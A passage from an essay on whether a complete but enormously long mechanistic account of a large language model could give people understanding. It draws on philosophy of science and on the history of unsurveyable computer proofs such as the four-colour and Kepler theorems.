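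Tests take less work than proofs. Gao suggests replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from the written explanations and checking whether the model still performs as well. This would expose summaries that leave out something important in ordinary use, but it could miss an exception that none of the test inputs triggers. Gao reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this sort that researchers can devise.

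With a valid certificate, a person could read eight pages about Kimi K2 and know that the other 720 million don't change the answer. They would understand the mechanism but would have to trust the program about exceptions, because checking for those themselves would probably mean reading the other pages.

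## What does it take for a person to understand an explanation?

Whether someone who has read only eight pages about Kimi K2 understands the model depends partly on what understanding is. Philosophers of science disagree about how much of an explanation a person must have in mind to understand something, and about whether a simplified explanation can be better than a complete one.

To see the differences, suppose that the 360-billion-word account of Kimi K2 exists and is complete and entirely true. A person owns a copy and can open it to any page, but will never read more than a small part of it.

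### Grasping a correct explanation

On the simplest view, from *No Understanding without Explanation* (Strevens, 2013), a person understands why something happens if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Young-earth creationists may follow every step of their story about a flood carving the Grand Canyon in a year, but the story is false, so they don't understand how the canyon formed. A person can also have a correct explanation and fail to grasp it. For example, someone might know Newton's laws and have heard from a reliable source that they imply Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but not see how. According to Strevens, this person doesn't understand Kepler's laws.

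The owner of the long account is in much the same position. They know that Kimi K2's behaviour follows from the account, but they can see how it follows only on the pages they have read. Reading scattered pages won't give them an understanding of the whole, because Strevens thinks a person must also grasp how the parts fit together. Grasp comes in degrees, though. Strevens's view rules out a full understanding of Kimi K2 but allows people to understand a single behaviour, such as how the model closes a bracket, if the explanation is short enough.

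Kareem Khalifa reaches a similar verdict in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), though his account relies on scientific knowledge rather than grasp. He argues that people understand something better as they know more of its correct explanations and how these are related, and as they do more to compare them with plausible rivals. Someone who simply accepted an AI system's explanation on trust would not have made any of those comparisons.

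Strevens left grasp unexplained in 2013. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens 2024) defines it as, roughly, the ability to recognise instances of the things an explanation mentions. A biology student may learn by rote when to replace a population's real size with a smaller "effective" one, and get every exercise right, but have only a weak grasp of the idea because they don't see why a model needs such a figure. By contrast, most dog owners can't define a dog, but they can recognise one, which is enough for them to follow an explanation of why dogs have such a good sense of smell.

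For networks, this suggests that a reader understands a feature if they can tell which texts would activate it. Knowing its label may not be enough. Anyone who trusted the mistaken label "sums ending in 5" for Anthropic's "6 plus 9" feature would have expected it to respond to 7 + 8. Understanding features also takes time. Learning to recognise the 34 million in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, at one minute each, would take 194 years of eight-hour days, while reading their descriptions would take eight years.

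### Being able to use it

Other philosophers care more about what people can do with an explanation. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with an intelligible theory, meaning one with qualities that make it easy for them to use. One test of intelligibility is whether they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this account fits nine fields. In astrophysics, someone can write a program that simulates a star from known physics and still have little idea which of the program's assumptions produced the result. They understand the simulation once they can see how the assumptions led to the result, perhaps by picturing how the star evolves.

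Gao and colleagues passed this test when they used their bracket circuit to predict a mistake. Nobody could do that with 360 billion words at once. But de Regt and colleagues regard the test as sufficient for intelligibility, not necessary, so a theory that fails it could still be intelligible. They also say that intelligibility depends on the reader's skills and background knowledge. An account that today's researchers can't use might be usable by people with different training or better ways of visualising it.

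In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski describe understanding as the ability to draw correct conclusions about what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, a person who can answer some questions of this kind but not others has partial understanding. This also suggests that understanding could be tested with an exam, and *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) proposes one for artefacts, with questions about changes in circumstances and changes in design. To test a person's understanding of a language model, an examiner might ask what the model would have answered if the question had mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, or what would happen if someone removed a particular attention head.

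A computer makes this test of understanding too easy. Anyone with the model's weights can change the prompt or delete an attention head, run the model, and read off the answer. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can't simply ban computers, because they think people extend their own reasoning when they work with models and simulations. But if a person understands whatever they can answer with a computer's help, the weights are enough and the mechanistic account adds nothing. So the test has to limit how much of the work the computer may do.

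### Having a short version in mind

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld counts only a person's own cognitive work toward their understanding. Someone who only knows which button launches a prediction program doesn't understand much. A scientist whose computer has just frozen may still understand a great deal, because they know what sort of result to expect and remember what earlier calculations showed.

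Wilkenfeld holds that a person understands something when they have a compact, accurate representation of it in mind and can work out from it whatever information the situation calls for. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow student who memorised an entire proof in logic for an exam. If the student had forgotten one line, even a trivial one, they would have lost the rest. A logician remembers the rules of the system and the general strategy, and can rebuild the proof from those. On this view, if two people can produce the same information, the one who can do it from a smaller representation understands better.

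This counts heavily against the long account. Wilkenfeld argues that understanding is a state of mind, so a representation too complicated for any human mind cannot be what we mean when we say that somebody understands. Even a person who had memorized all 360 billion words, but could do nothing else with them, would be like the student with the proof.

On the same view, a person who has a good short version of an explanation can count as understanding it. Wilkenfeld's example is economics, where a few principles of supply and demand, simple enough for a school textbook, let people predict what a hurricane on the Gulf Coast will do to oil prices without a description of the whole economy. If there were comparable principles for language models, a person who knew them could understand Kimi K2 fairly well even if they had read almost none of the account.

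One of Wilkenfeld's arguments for compression doesn't apply to networks, however. Measurements of the world contain random errors that won't recur, so it's usually better to remember a simple curve that passes near the data points than a complicated one that fits every deviation. A network's small deviations from a simple rule are part of what it computes, not measurement errors, and they recur every time it gets the same input. A person who leaves them out may understand the network's successes better than its failures.

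### Explanations that are strictly false

Wilkenfeld asks for an accurate representation, but would drop the requirement if the arguments against it proved convincing. The best-known of these come from Catherine Elgin. *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* (Grimm 2006) describes her position as the view that people can understand something without having the truth about it, and sometimes understand it precisely because an idealisation departs from the truth. For example, the ideal gas model ignores the forces that real molecules exert on one another at a distance. Leaving out these forces makes it much easier to see why a gas resists compression.

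Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that such falsehoods are everywhere in science and that scientists mostly don't intend to remove them later. The world is too complex for people with limited minds and particular purposes to do without them. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes Potochnik's remark that understanding requires "successful mastery, in some sense, of the target". A page of deliberate simplifications might give people more mastery of Kimi K2 than the long account, even though only the long account is entirely true. For Elgin and Potochnik, the page could then be the better explanation.

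Strevens replies that the gas model, properly interpreted, means only that long-range forces make no difference to the rough relation between pressure and volume, and this is true. An idealisation is acceptable when what it ignores makes no difference to what people want explained.

This test is useful for simplified accounts of networks. For example, one explanation of the small transformer in the compact-proof experiments is that it attends to the largest number and copies it. This is strictly false, because the network also gives smaller numbers some attention. The explanation still passes if people want to know why the network nearly always answers correctly, since the attention to smaller numbers hardly matters for that. But that attention may be the entire reason the network fails on about one input in 1,250, so the explanation may not pass if people want to understand those failures.

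A short, inaccurate account can be better for most purposes than a longer, more accurate one, yet useless to someone investigating rare failures. A reader who has only the short account may be unable to tell whether it is adequate for their purpose, because it omits the details they would need to judge that.

### Opaque in practice, or to creatures like us

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the elements of it that are relevant to what they are trying to know. The opacity may be temporary, as when a program's manual is in a language they haven't learned yet. A process is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. Many simulations are essentially opaque to humans because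 no one could go through all the steps.

Writing the long account would remove much of Kimi K2's opacity, because a person could look up any one of its circuits and check it. But reading the whole account would take far longer than a lifetime, and a limited lifespan is presumably part of human nature. So on Humphreys's definition, length alone could make Kimi K2 essentially opaque to people, even if no single page were difficult.

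But the definition covers only relevant elements, and much of the account may be irrelevant to any given purpose. If nearly all of it were facts to look up, and a reader cared only about the mechanisms, understanding them would be extremely laborious but possible.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", rather than opacity, is usually what limits how much scientists can learn about the world from networks that nobody can follow. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to be about. A network that classifies skin lesions can help doctors understand skin cancer, because plenty of independent evidence links a lesion's appearance to disease. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs may be equally complex, but it explains very little about orientation because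 nobody has good evidence of how the visual cues relate to it.

Sullivan's argument mostly doesn't apply when the network itself is the object of study. Doctors can use a network to learn about skin without understanding its inner workings, but interpretability researchers want to understand those workings. There is also no uncertainty about how a complete, faithful account relates to the network it describes, so complexity is the main obstacle left.

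The account's labels are an exception that is easy to overlook. Suppose the account describes a feature as standing for deception. Even if it is exactly right about when the feature is active and what it does, readers will still need evidence that this pattern matches what people mean by deception, and details about the network alone can't provide that evidence. The labels therefore reintroduce link uncertainty, and they are the part of the account that people are most likely to read.

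### Can a group understand what no member does?

If the account is too long for one person, perhaps a large enough team could understand it between them. Physics has teams like this. In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, jointly published a paper with 5,154 authors measuring the mass of the Higgs boson. Presumably none of them knew the magnets, the electronics, the software and the statistics in full detail.

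Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly in terms of knowledge. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses an earlier physics paper with 99 authors and concludes that we must accept one of two odd ideas. Either individuals can know things on evidence only other people have, or the group is the knower. Karin Knorr Cetina, who spent years observing physicists at CERN for *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), leaned towards the second.

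If a group can know something, views that tie understanding to ability make it natural to say that a group can understand something too. If the collaboration is asked how its result would change if a detector's calibration were slightly off, it will give a good answer that no member could have worked out alone. If understanding consists in answering such questions, it seems arbitrary to require one person to do all the work.

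Strevens, however, requires that people grasp how the parts of an explanation fit together, which seems to require a single mind that grasps the whole. A thousand people who each know one line of a proof do not obviously understand the proof. Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a state of persons but allows that institutions might understand things too, though perhaps only because their members do.

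The comparison with CERN is also too favorable, because most of those physicists presumably knew, in outline, how the measurement worked and where their own part belonged. People who divided up the account of Kimi K2 might have no outline at all. Because of self-repair, a reader who knew only one attention head might then wrongly predict what would happen without it, and would have no reason to consult whoever had read about its backup.

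A well-organised team has to be able to find out whose pages are relevant to a question. To do that, it needs a person who knows how the pages are connected, or a program that can trace the connections. It may not matter much whether we call the team's ability "understanding".

### What counts as a good explanation of a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have made the most systematic attempt to apply this literature to neural networks. They require a valid mechanistic explanation to meet four conditions. It concerns the model itself, not surrounding software such as search tools or the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities. It refers to things that exist inside the model (they call this "ontic"). It traces the chain of causes from input to output without gaps. And it makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

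These conditions leave little room for Elgin's useful falsehoods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation built on idealisations may provide good rules of thumb, but they don't count it as mechanistic. The long account of Kimi K2 easily counts as mechanistic, but the page of simplifications that people could read might not. They also say that the best explanation depends on the concepts readers start with and what they want to do, so a valid explanation may be a poor one for a particular reader.

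To compare valid explanations, they set out a list of "explanatory virtues" in *Evaluating Explanations*, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science. The main ones are:

| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The observed data are probable if the explanation is true |
| Precision | The predictions are narrow and rule out a lot |
| Unification | Facts that looked separate turn out to be connected |
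| Consistency | There are no contradictions |
| Simplicity | The explanation involves few entities, or takes few bits to write down or generate |
| Fruitfulness | It fits data that nobody had when they formulated it |
| Hard to vary | Small changes make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks |

They give most of these a formula. To measure how well an explanation E ties together observations x₁, x₂ and so on, for example, they use

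$$\log \frac{P(x_1, x_2, \ldots \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)\cdots}$$

Suppose an explanation implies that a model will answer two questions either both correctly or both incorrectly, with even odds. If the model gets both right, the explanation gave that result a probability of 1/2. Treating the questions separately would have given it 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the explanation scores one bit for the connection between the questions.

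An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its score for accuracy minus complexity:

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

where x is all the observed data and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. Adding a special exception that takes 20 bits to state, and makes the data only 5 bits less surprising, lowers the score by 15. This discourages researchers from patching a bad explanation every time it fails.

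Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification and lawfulness. But they define a virtue as a sign that an explanation is true, not that people can follow it. The long account is true by assumption, so most of these virtues are irrelevant here. Simplicity also helps readers, but an explanation is only simple relative to its alternatives, and the simplest true account of Kimi K2 might still run to billions of words.

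*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) objects that the virtues don't always single out one explanation. Researchers have found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, all faithful and all as small as possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to uncover. *The Dead Salmons* instead follows Potochnik in arguing that a network has no single correct explanation, and that the appropriate description depends on what people want it for. If that's right, readers could be free to choose the most readable of several equally good explanations. But the paper also cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts, and warns that a larger explanation may give them no insight even if it is correct.

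### Are the explanations inside a network accessible to people?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people could understand a good explanation, given enough time and memory. The strong form says that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, while the weak form says they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the idea from the physicist David Deutsch and compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Human minds might be general-purpose in a similar way, able to understand whatever any comparable mind can.

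However, one computer can simulate any other only if it has unlimited time and storage, and a shortage of time could make a long account essentially opaque to people in Humphreys's sense. The principle also applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Until someone does, it's unclear whether the principle covers frontier models.

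Optimism would also be wrong if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms however long they tried. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take this possibility seriously in *Xeno-Interpretability*. One of their arguments is that if a network's internal state can take N values, there are 2^N ways of sorting those values into two groups, and people could write compact descriptions of only a tiny fraction of them. This is true but proves little, because almost all of these groupings are arbitrary and no network uses them. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that whether trained models use distinctions beyond human concepts is an empirical question.

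Their stronger argument is that the familiar concepts interpretability researchers keep finding inside models, such as refusal, sentiment and places, may reflect how researchers search more than what the models contain. Researchers usually start with a concept that people already have and look for it, and even methods that start without one get credit for producing features that people can name.

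Pierucci and colleagues also point out that researchers could locate such a feature, switch it on and off, and measure the effects without being able to say what it represents. A complete account would then contain true entries that explain nothing to a human reader. Strevens's work on grasp suggests that some of these entries might be easier to grasp than they seem. People learn to recognise many things they can't define, such as dogs, and might learn to recognise an unnamed feature from enough examples. That would take practice, and practice wouldn't help if the feature's instances had nothing in common that a person could perceive.

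## Does a proof that nobody can read through give knowledge?

Mathematicians have argued since 1976 about the proof of the four-colour theorem, which is too long for any person to check. A proof is surveyable if a person can go through it and check it as a whole. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that every proof must be surveyable, according to *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017). The four-colour proof was the first famous one that plainly wasn't, and the arguments about it apply fairly directly to a 360-billion-word account of a network.

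### Four colours are enough

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to make neighbouring countries differ on any flat map. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 after colouring a map of the counties of England.

Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the eventual proof back to a failed one by the barrister Alfred Kempe in 1879. Kempe's strategy amounts to looking for the smallest map that needs five colours and showing that it can't exist. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner. If such a map has F countries, they have on average

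$$6 - \frac{12}{F}$$

sides, so at least one country has five sides or fewer. Suppose that the smallest five-colour map contained a country with three sides. Without that country, the map would be smaller, so four colours would be enough for it. The missing country's three neighbours would use at most three of them, which leaves a colour free. The map therefore never needed five colours. Kempe dealt with two-sided and four-sided countries in similar ways, but the argument for five-sided ones required two simultaneous swaps of colours, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that these can interfere with each other.

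Later mathematicians replaced the pentagon with larger groups of countries, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can extend to it, perhaps after some colour swaps. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable list of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain a configuration on the list, but no reducible configuration can appear in that map.

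Checking that a configuration is reducible is routine but long. In 1913 George Birkhoff checked a diamond of four pentagons with six countries around it. Those six countries have 31 essentially different colourings. Of these, 16 extend to the diamond directly and the other 15 after colours are swapped. With 14 surrounding countries, there are 199,291 colourings.

Mathematicians show that a list is unavoidable with a method called discharging. They give each country with k sides a charge of 6 − k, so the total charge on any map is 12. Suppose some map has no country with fewer than five sides, no two adjacent pentagons, and no pentagon next to a hexagon. Each pentagon starts with a charge of 1 and passes a fifth of it to each neighbour, all of which have at least seven sides. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it would need six pentagons among its seven neighbours to become positive, but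 then two pentagons would be adjacent. Larger countries stay negative too. No country ends up with a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, so no such map exists.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof used the same method with 487 rules for moving charge. They applied the rules by hand to about 10,000 neighbourhoods, and computers spent 1,200 hours testing about 2,000 configurations for reducibility. The published list had 1,482 configurations. They estimated that a person working full time would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations.

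*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's recollection that an audience for his and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem split by age. Those over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while those under 40 could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations. Laurel Appel spent a month on those pages and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. Haken was reassured by how quickly they could repair the mistakes. If one configuration was faulty, they could easily replace it with others.

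Four mathematicians who tried to read the proof in 1993 soon gave up and devised their own. Their proof, in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1994; final version 1997), needs only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. A person could check the unavoidability half in a few months, or a computer in a few minutes. The reducibility half is still far too long for a person to check. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, counts about 20 million cases for each of the 137 largest configurations. Checking those alone, at one case a second, would take 87 years without a break.

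### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, a proof traditionally convinces people, is surveyable (a person can check all of it), and is formalisable (someone could rewrite it as a series of steps in a formal language). Appel and Haken's proof convinces people and is formalisable, but nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians who accept the theorem are therefore relying on the computer, and their confidence in computers rests on facts about the physical world, such as whether the hardware works. This makes running the program a sort of experiment. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first that people knew a posteriori, from experience, and that mathematics could no longer claim a certainty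 that no natural science can match.

If that's right, it is an unusual kind of experiment, because Appel and Haken's program covered every case the argument required. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that extensive calculations supported the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Those calculations covered only some of the cases.

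Secco and Pereira also complain that Tymoczko used "surveyable" to mean several different things, including taking in a proof at a glance, checking each step, and doing the calculations by hand. Tymoczko conceded that a complete printout of the computer's work would not be much use to mathematicians, even though it would make every step available for checking. This suggests that having access to every step is different from seeing how a proof works.

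### Four replies

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician produces an argument too complex for Teller to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, because the difficulty reflects only Teller's own limits. If a computer uses the same methods of proof as people, its output is also a proof in that sense, even if no mathematician can follow it. The possibility of hidden errors means that the proof may be incorrect, but doesn't make it a new kind of proof.

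This is convincing about what a proof is, but it doesn't settle how anyone knows that a particular unread proof is correct, which was at least half of Tymoczko's point.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that relying on the computer's work means relying on experience, but denied that this was new. People who multiply large numbers on paper also rely on their eyesight, their attention and the ink not changing. If such reliance makes a result empirical, much of mathematics was already empirical before computers.

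Tyler Burge's reply goes further by explaining how an unread calculation could give someone the same sort of justification as reading it. Burge had argued that people have a basic warrant to rely on what others tell them, without first collecting evidence that the speaker is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes that he later extended this work to computer-aided proof. Memory is the easiest case. Someone on line 50 of a proof has to remember that they established line 3, but this doesn't make the proof an experiment on their memory. Memory preserves the justification they had when they worked through line 3. Testimony can pass a justification from one person to another in much the same way, and a computer that carries out a proof can pass one to its user. Memory, testimony and computers can all fail, and a good reason for doubt removes the warrant, but while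 they work they add no evidence.

The reply works only if the computer has a justification to pass on. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge about Appel and Haken's program, because it only automated reasoning of a kind that people do. They argue that large language models are different, because a model's internal workings are too opaque for users to treat its answer as the result of such reasoning. Attaching a program that checks proofs the way a person would removes this obstacle. If an AI interpreter merely said that an account was complete, we would therefore have less reason to believe it than if a separate program had checked a proof of completeness.

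In *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (2006), Bassler distinguishes local from global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if people can check its steps one by one, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why the steps together are enough to prove the theorem. A sceptic can check any single step of the four-colour proof with a pencil, such as one colouring of one configuration. Nobody can check them all this way, and Tymoczko objected that this complete check was missing. The proof is globally surveyable to a degree. People can see in an hour or so why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, but nobody can tell by looking over the list that it is unavoidable and that its configurations are reducible.

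In *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, Lamberov (2024) adds a "mesoscopic" kind of surveyability, in which people grasp elementary steps in groups. A reader who followed one branch of a layered account would survey it in roughly this way.

Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that the four-colour theorem is known a posteriori, but still thinks that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. The history of the problem supports this. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto found that the theorem would follow if one particular configuration had a property called reducibility, and that configuration was on an existing list of reducible ones. Rumours of a solution spread, but a computer then ran for 26 hours and showed that the list was wrong.

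### The referees give up

The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It reduces the problem to one ball and its close neighbours, and represents each possible counterexample as a graph of points and lines. One program lists all such graphs, another shows that no actual arrangement of balls could fit any of them, and a third proves the many inequalities that the argument needs.

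Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recounts that twelve referees worked on the proof for years, until they "became exhausted and quit". They had checked many specific claims and found each one essentially correct. According to an account quoted in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the review left them with "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of this proof approach". The full proof came out in 2006 without complete certification from the referees.

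The referees found no serious fault in the parts of the proof they examined and inferred that the rest was probably sound. Their finding was reasonable evidence, but of the same kind as testing a network on a sample of inputs.

Hales had already started a project to remove the doubt. Between 2003 and 2014, a large international group rewrote the argument as a formal proof, in which a program checks every inference back to the axioms. The formal proof has about half a million lines and took an estimated 20 person-years of work. The group corrected hundreds of small errors in the original text and a more significant one in its hardest part.

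The formal proof settled the conjecture but didn't show whether the 1998 proof was right. The group had replaced much of the 1998 proof, partly because Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide up the space around the balls in 2007. Hales and colleagues say they can't certify that the original is free of errors. This hardly matters to anyone who only wants to know how densely balls can pack.

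### What a proof checker leaves to read

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Gonthier explains that running the original code again is weak evidence, because the most common cause of "computer error" is a mistake by the programmer, and the same code repeats the same mistake. People use a proof checker on many different proofs, so its faults are more likely to be found.

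A good checker also requires people to trust only a very small part of its code. HOL Light, which the Kepler project used for most of its work, has three axioms and ten basic rules of inference. A kernel of a few hundred lines of code applies them, and nothing counts as a theorem unless the kernel has produced it. The rest of the system can be long, complicated and full of bugs, because if a faulty search program suggests an invalid step, the kernel rejects it and the user gets no theorem. People can read the whole kernel, and researchers have formally verified it. The Kepler group also replayed the main part of its proof in a second checker.

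But a checker establishes only that the stated theorem follows from the axioms. A person still has to read the statement and every definition in it. In 2000 Gonthier proved that part of the four-colour code was correct, then realised that his definition of "correct" might be wrong. The only remedy was to formalise the entire theorem, which he finished doing in 2005. According to Wilson, the proof has some 60,000 lines. A sceptic can skip nearly all of them, but has to read about 40 lines that define maps and colourings and about 100 that set out the properties of the real numbers.

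The formal Kepler statement is just as short. It treats a packing as a set of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, no two of them less than 2 apart. For every packing there is a number c such that a sphere of any radius r ≥ 1 contains at most

$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

of the centres. A ball of radius 1 takes up 1/r³ of such a sphere, so dividing by r³ gives the proportion that the balls fill, apart from those that stick out at the edge. It is at most π/√18, or about 0.74, plus c/r, which shrinks to nothing as the sphere grows. If someone had typed 3 instead of 2 for the minimum distance, the checker would have accepted a correct proof of a much weaker theorem. Only a person who knew what the conjecture was meant to say would have noticed.

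Real projects also give a careful reader more to check than the kernel and one formula. The list of graphs in the Kepler proof comes from a different checker, Isabelle. Hales translated the result by hand into HOL Light, where it is an assumption, and he calls this translation "the weakest link". The inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time in many separate sessions, so the group needed a modified version of HOL Light to combine the results. These gaps are small compared with the ones the referees could not resolve.

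The same arrangement could give people strong grounds for trusting an account of a frontier model that they will never read, if someone can state briefly what the account should guarantee. That is easy for a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of inputs, which compact proofs about small networks establish. It is much harder for a claim such as "this model never deceives its users", because nobody has a 40-line definition of deception, and a checker would use whatever definition it was given, even if it was wrong.

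### Confidence without understanding

Mathematicians now have excellent reason to believe both theorems, although nobody has read either proof from beginning to end. A proof therefore does not have to be surveyable for people to be confident in its result. Surveyability may still be necessary for understanding, which the checkers were never meant to provide.

The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that Appel and Haken's proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true. He thought it made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because an unavoidable list of reducible configurations exists and there seems to be no more to say. More than twenty years after the proof, Robin Thomas, who helped produce the shorter list, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result "is not yet fully understood". The existence of several lists strengthens the complaint. One has 1,482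 configurations, another has 633, and a third, published by John Steinberger in 2008, has 2,832. Since any of them will do, the details of one list can hardly be the reason that four colours are enough, and to explain the theorem we would need to know why such lists exist at all.

Edward Swart objected that if this proof explains nothing, neither does any other proof that works through a list of cases. That may be too sweeping, because a person who works through five cases can often see what they have in common, but nobody can work through 20 million cases for a single configuration.

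Verifying the long account of Kimi K2 would make its owner more confident in it but not give them the grasp that Strevens requires for understanding. Weatherall and Wolfson likewise hold, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value.

Formal proof has sometimes improved understanding, however. Having to make every step explicit led Gonthier to simpler arguments and what he believes is a new definition of a planar map. He considers this perhaps the most promising aspect of formal proof, since it "compels us to understand why a proof works". He gained these insights by writing the proof himself, mainly while working on the theory of maps, which took a few years to sort out. The reducibility check took a few months of part-time work, and once he had proved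 the checking procedure correct, each configuration needed only a few lines of text and a long computation. If an AI system writes the formal proof, people will get such insights only by studying it, and whether they can learn much that way is a separate question.

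## Have people come to understand proofs that machines produced?

By December 2026 machines had produced many proofs, including one with 17 million lines. Mathematicians had learned a good deal from some of them and almost nothing from others. These proofs are the closest precedent for a complete account of a frontier model, which would also be long, correct and written largely by AI systems.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

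In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston (1994) argued that mathematicians want understanding more than answers. He attributed the unease over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem to a wish to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. He defined mathematicians as the people who advance human understanding of mathematics.

As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recounts, Thurston was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that he gave "beautiful but insufficient hints" of one of his proofs and never fully published it. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn replied that there are many levels of understanding. They warned Thurston, a mathematician of extraordinary power, not to assume that the informal explanations that satisfied him would be enough for others. Proof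 checkers can now supply the rigour that Jaffe and Quinn asked for, but often they provide none of the understanding that Thurston wanted.

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, writes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that mathematicians used to treat a new proof as a sign that somebody understood something new, but that it is a much weaker sign if machines can produce proofs nobody understands. He would give academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for proofs. To judge whether people have understood a machine's proof, we can therefore ask what they can say or do afterwards, besides stating that the theorem is true.

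### A million cases

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for determining whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but no such colouring exists once 7,825 is included.

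There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, far too many to try. But some colours force others. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue. Since 5, 12 and 13 are also a triple, making 12 blue would then force 13 to be red. One program looked for numbers whose colours would force many others and tried both colours for each, which split the problem into about a million cases. A second program followed the forced colours in each case until some number had to be both red and blue. It also recorded the cause of each contradiction so that it could avoid repeating it. This took about two days on 800 processor cores, and every case ended in a contradiction.

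The record of these steps takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues verified it with a checker and published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct it. Reading the whole record would take about 250,000 years, at six bytes a word and 250 words a minute.

Afterwards, people could say that the limit is 7,825, but not why it isn't 5,000 or 50,000. Nobody seems to have found a general reason since. The researchers did learn something about searching, because their rules for choosing which numbers to colour first made the problem manageable. Those rules can help with other large searches, but they don't explain anything about Pythagorean triples.

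### Fifteen thousand pages by people

The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups is also too long for one reader, but people wrote it. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

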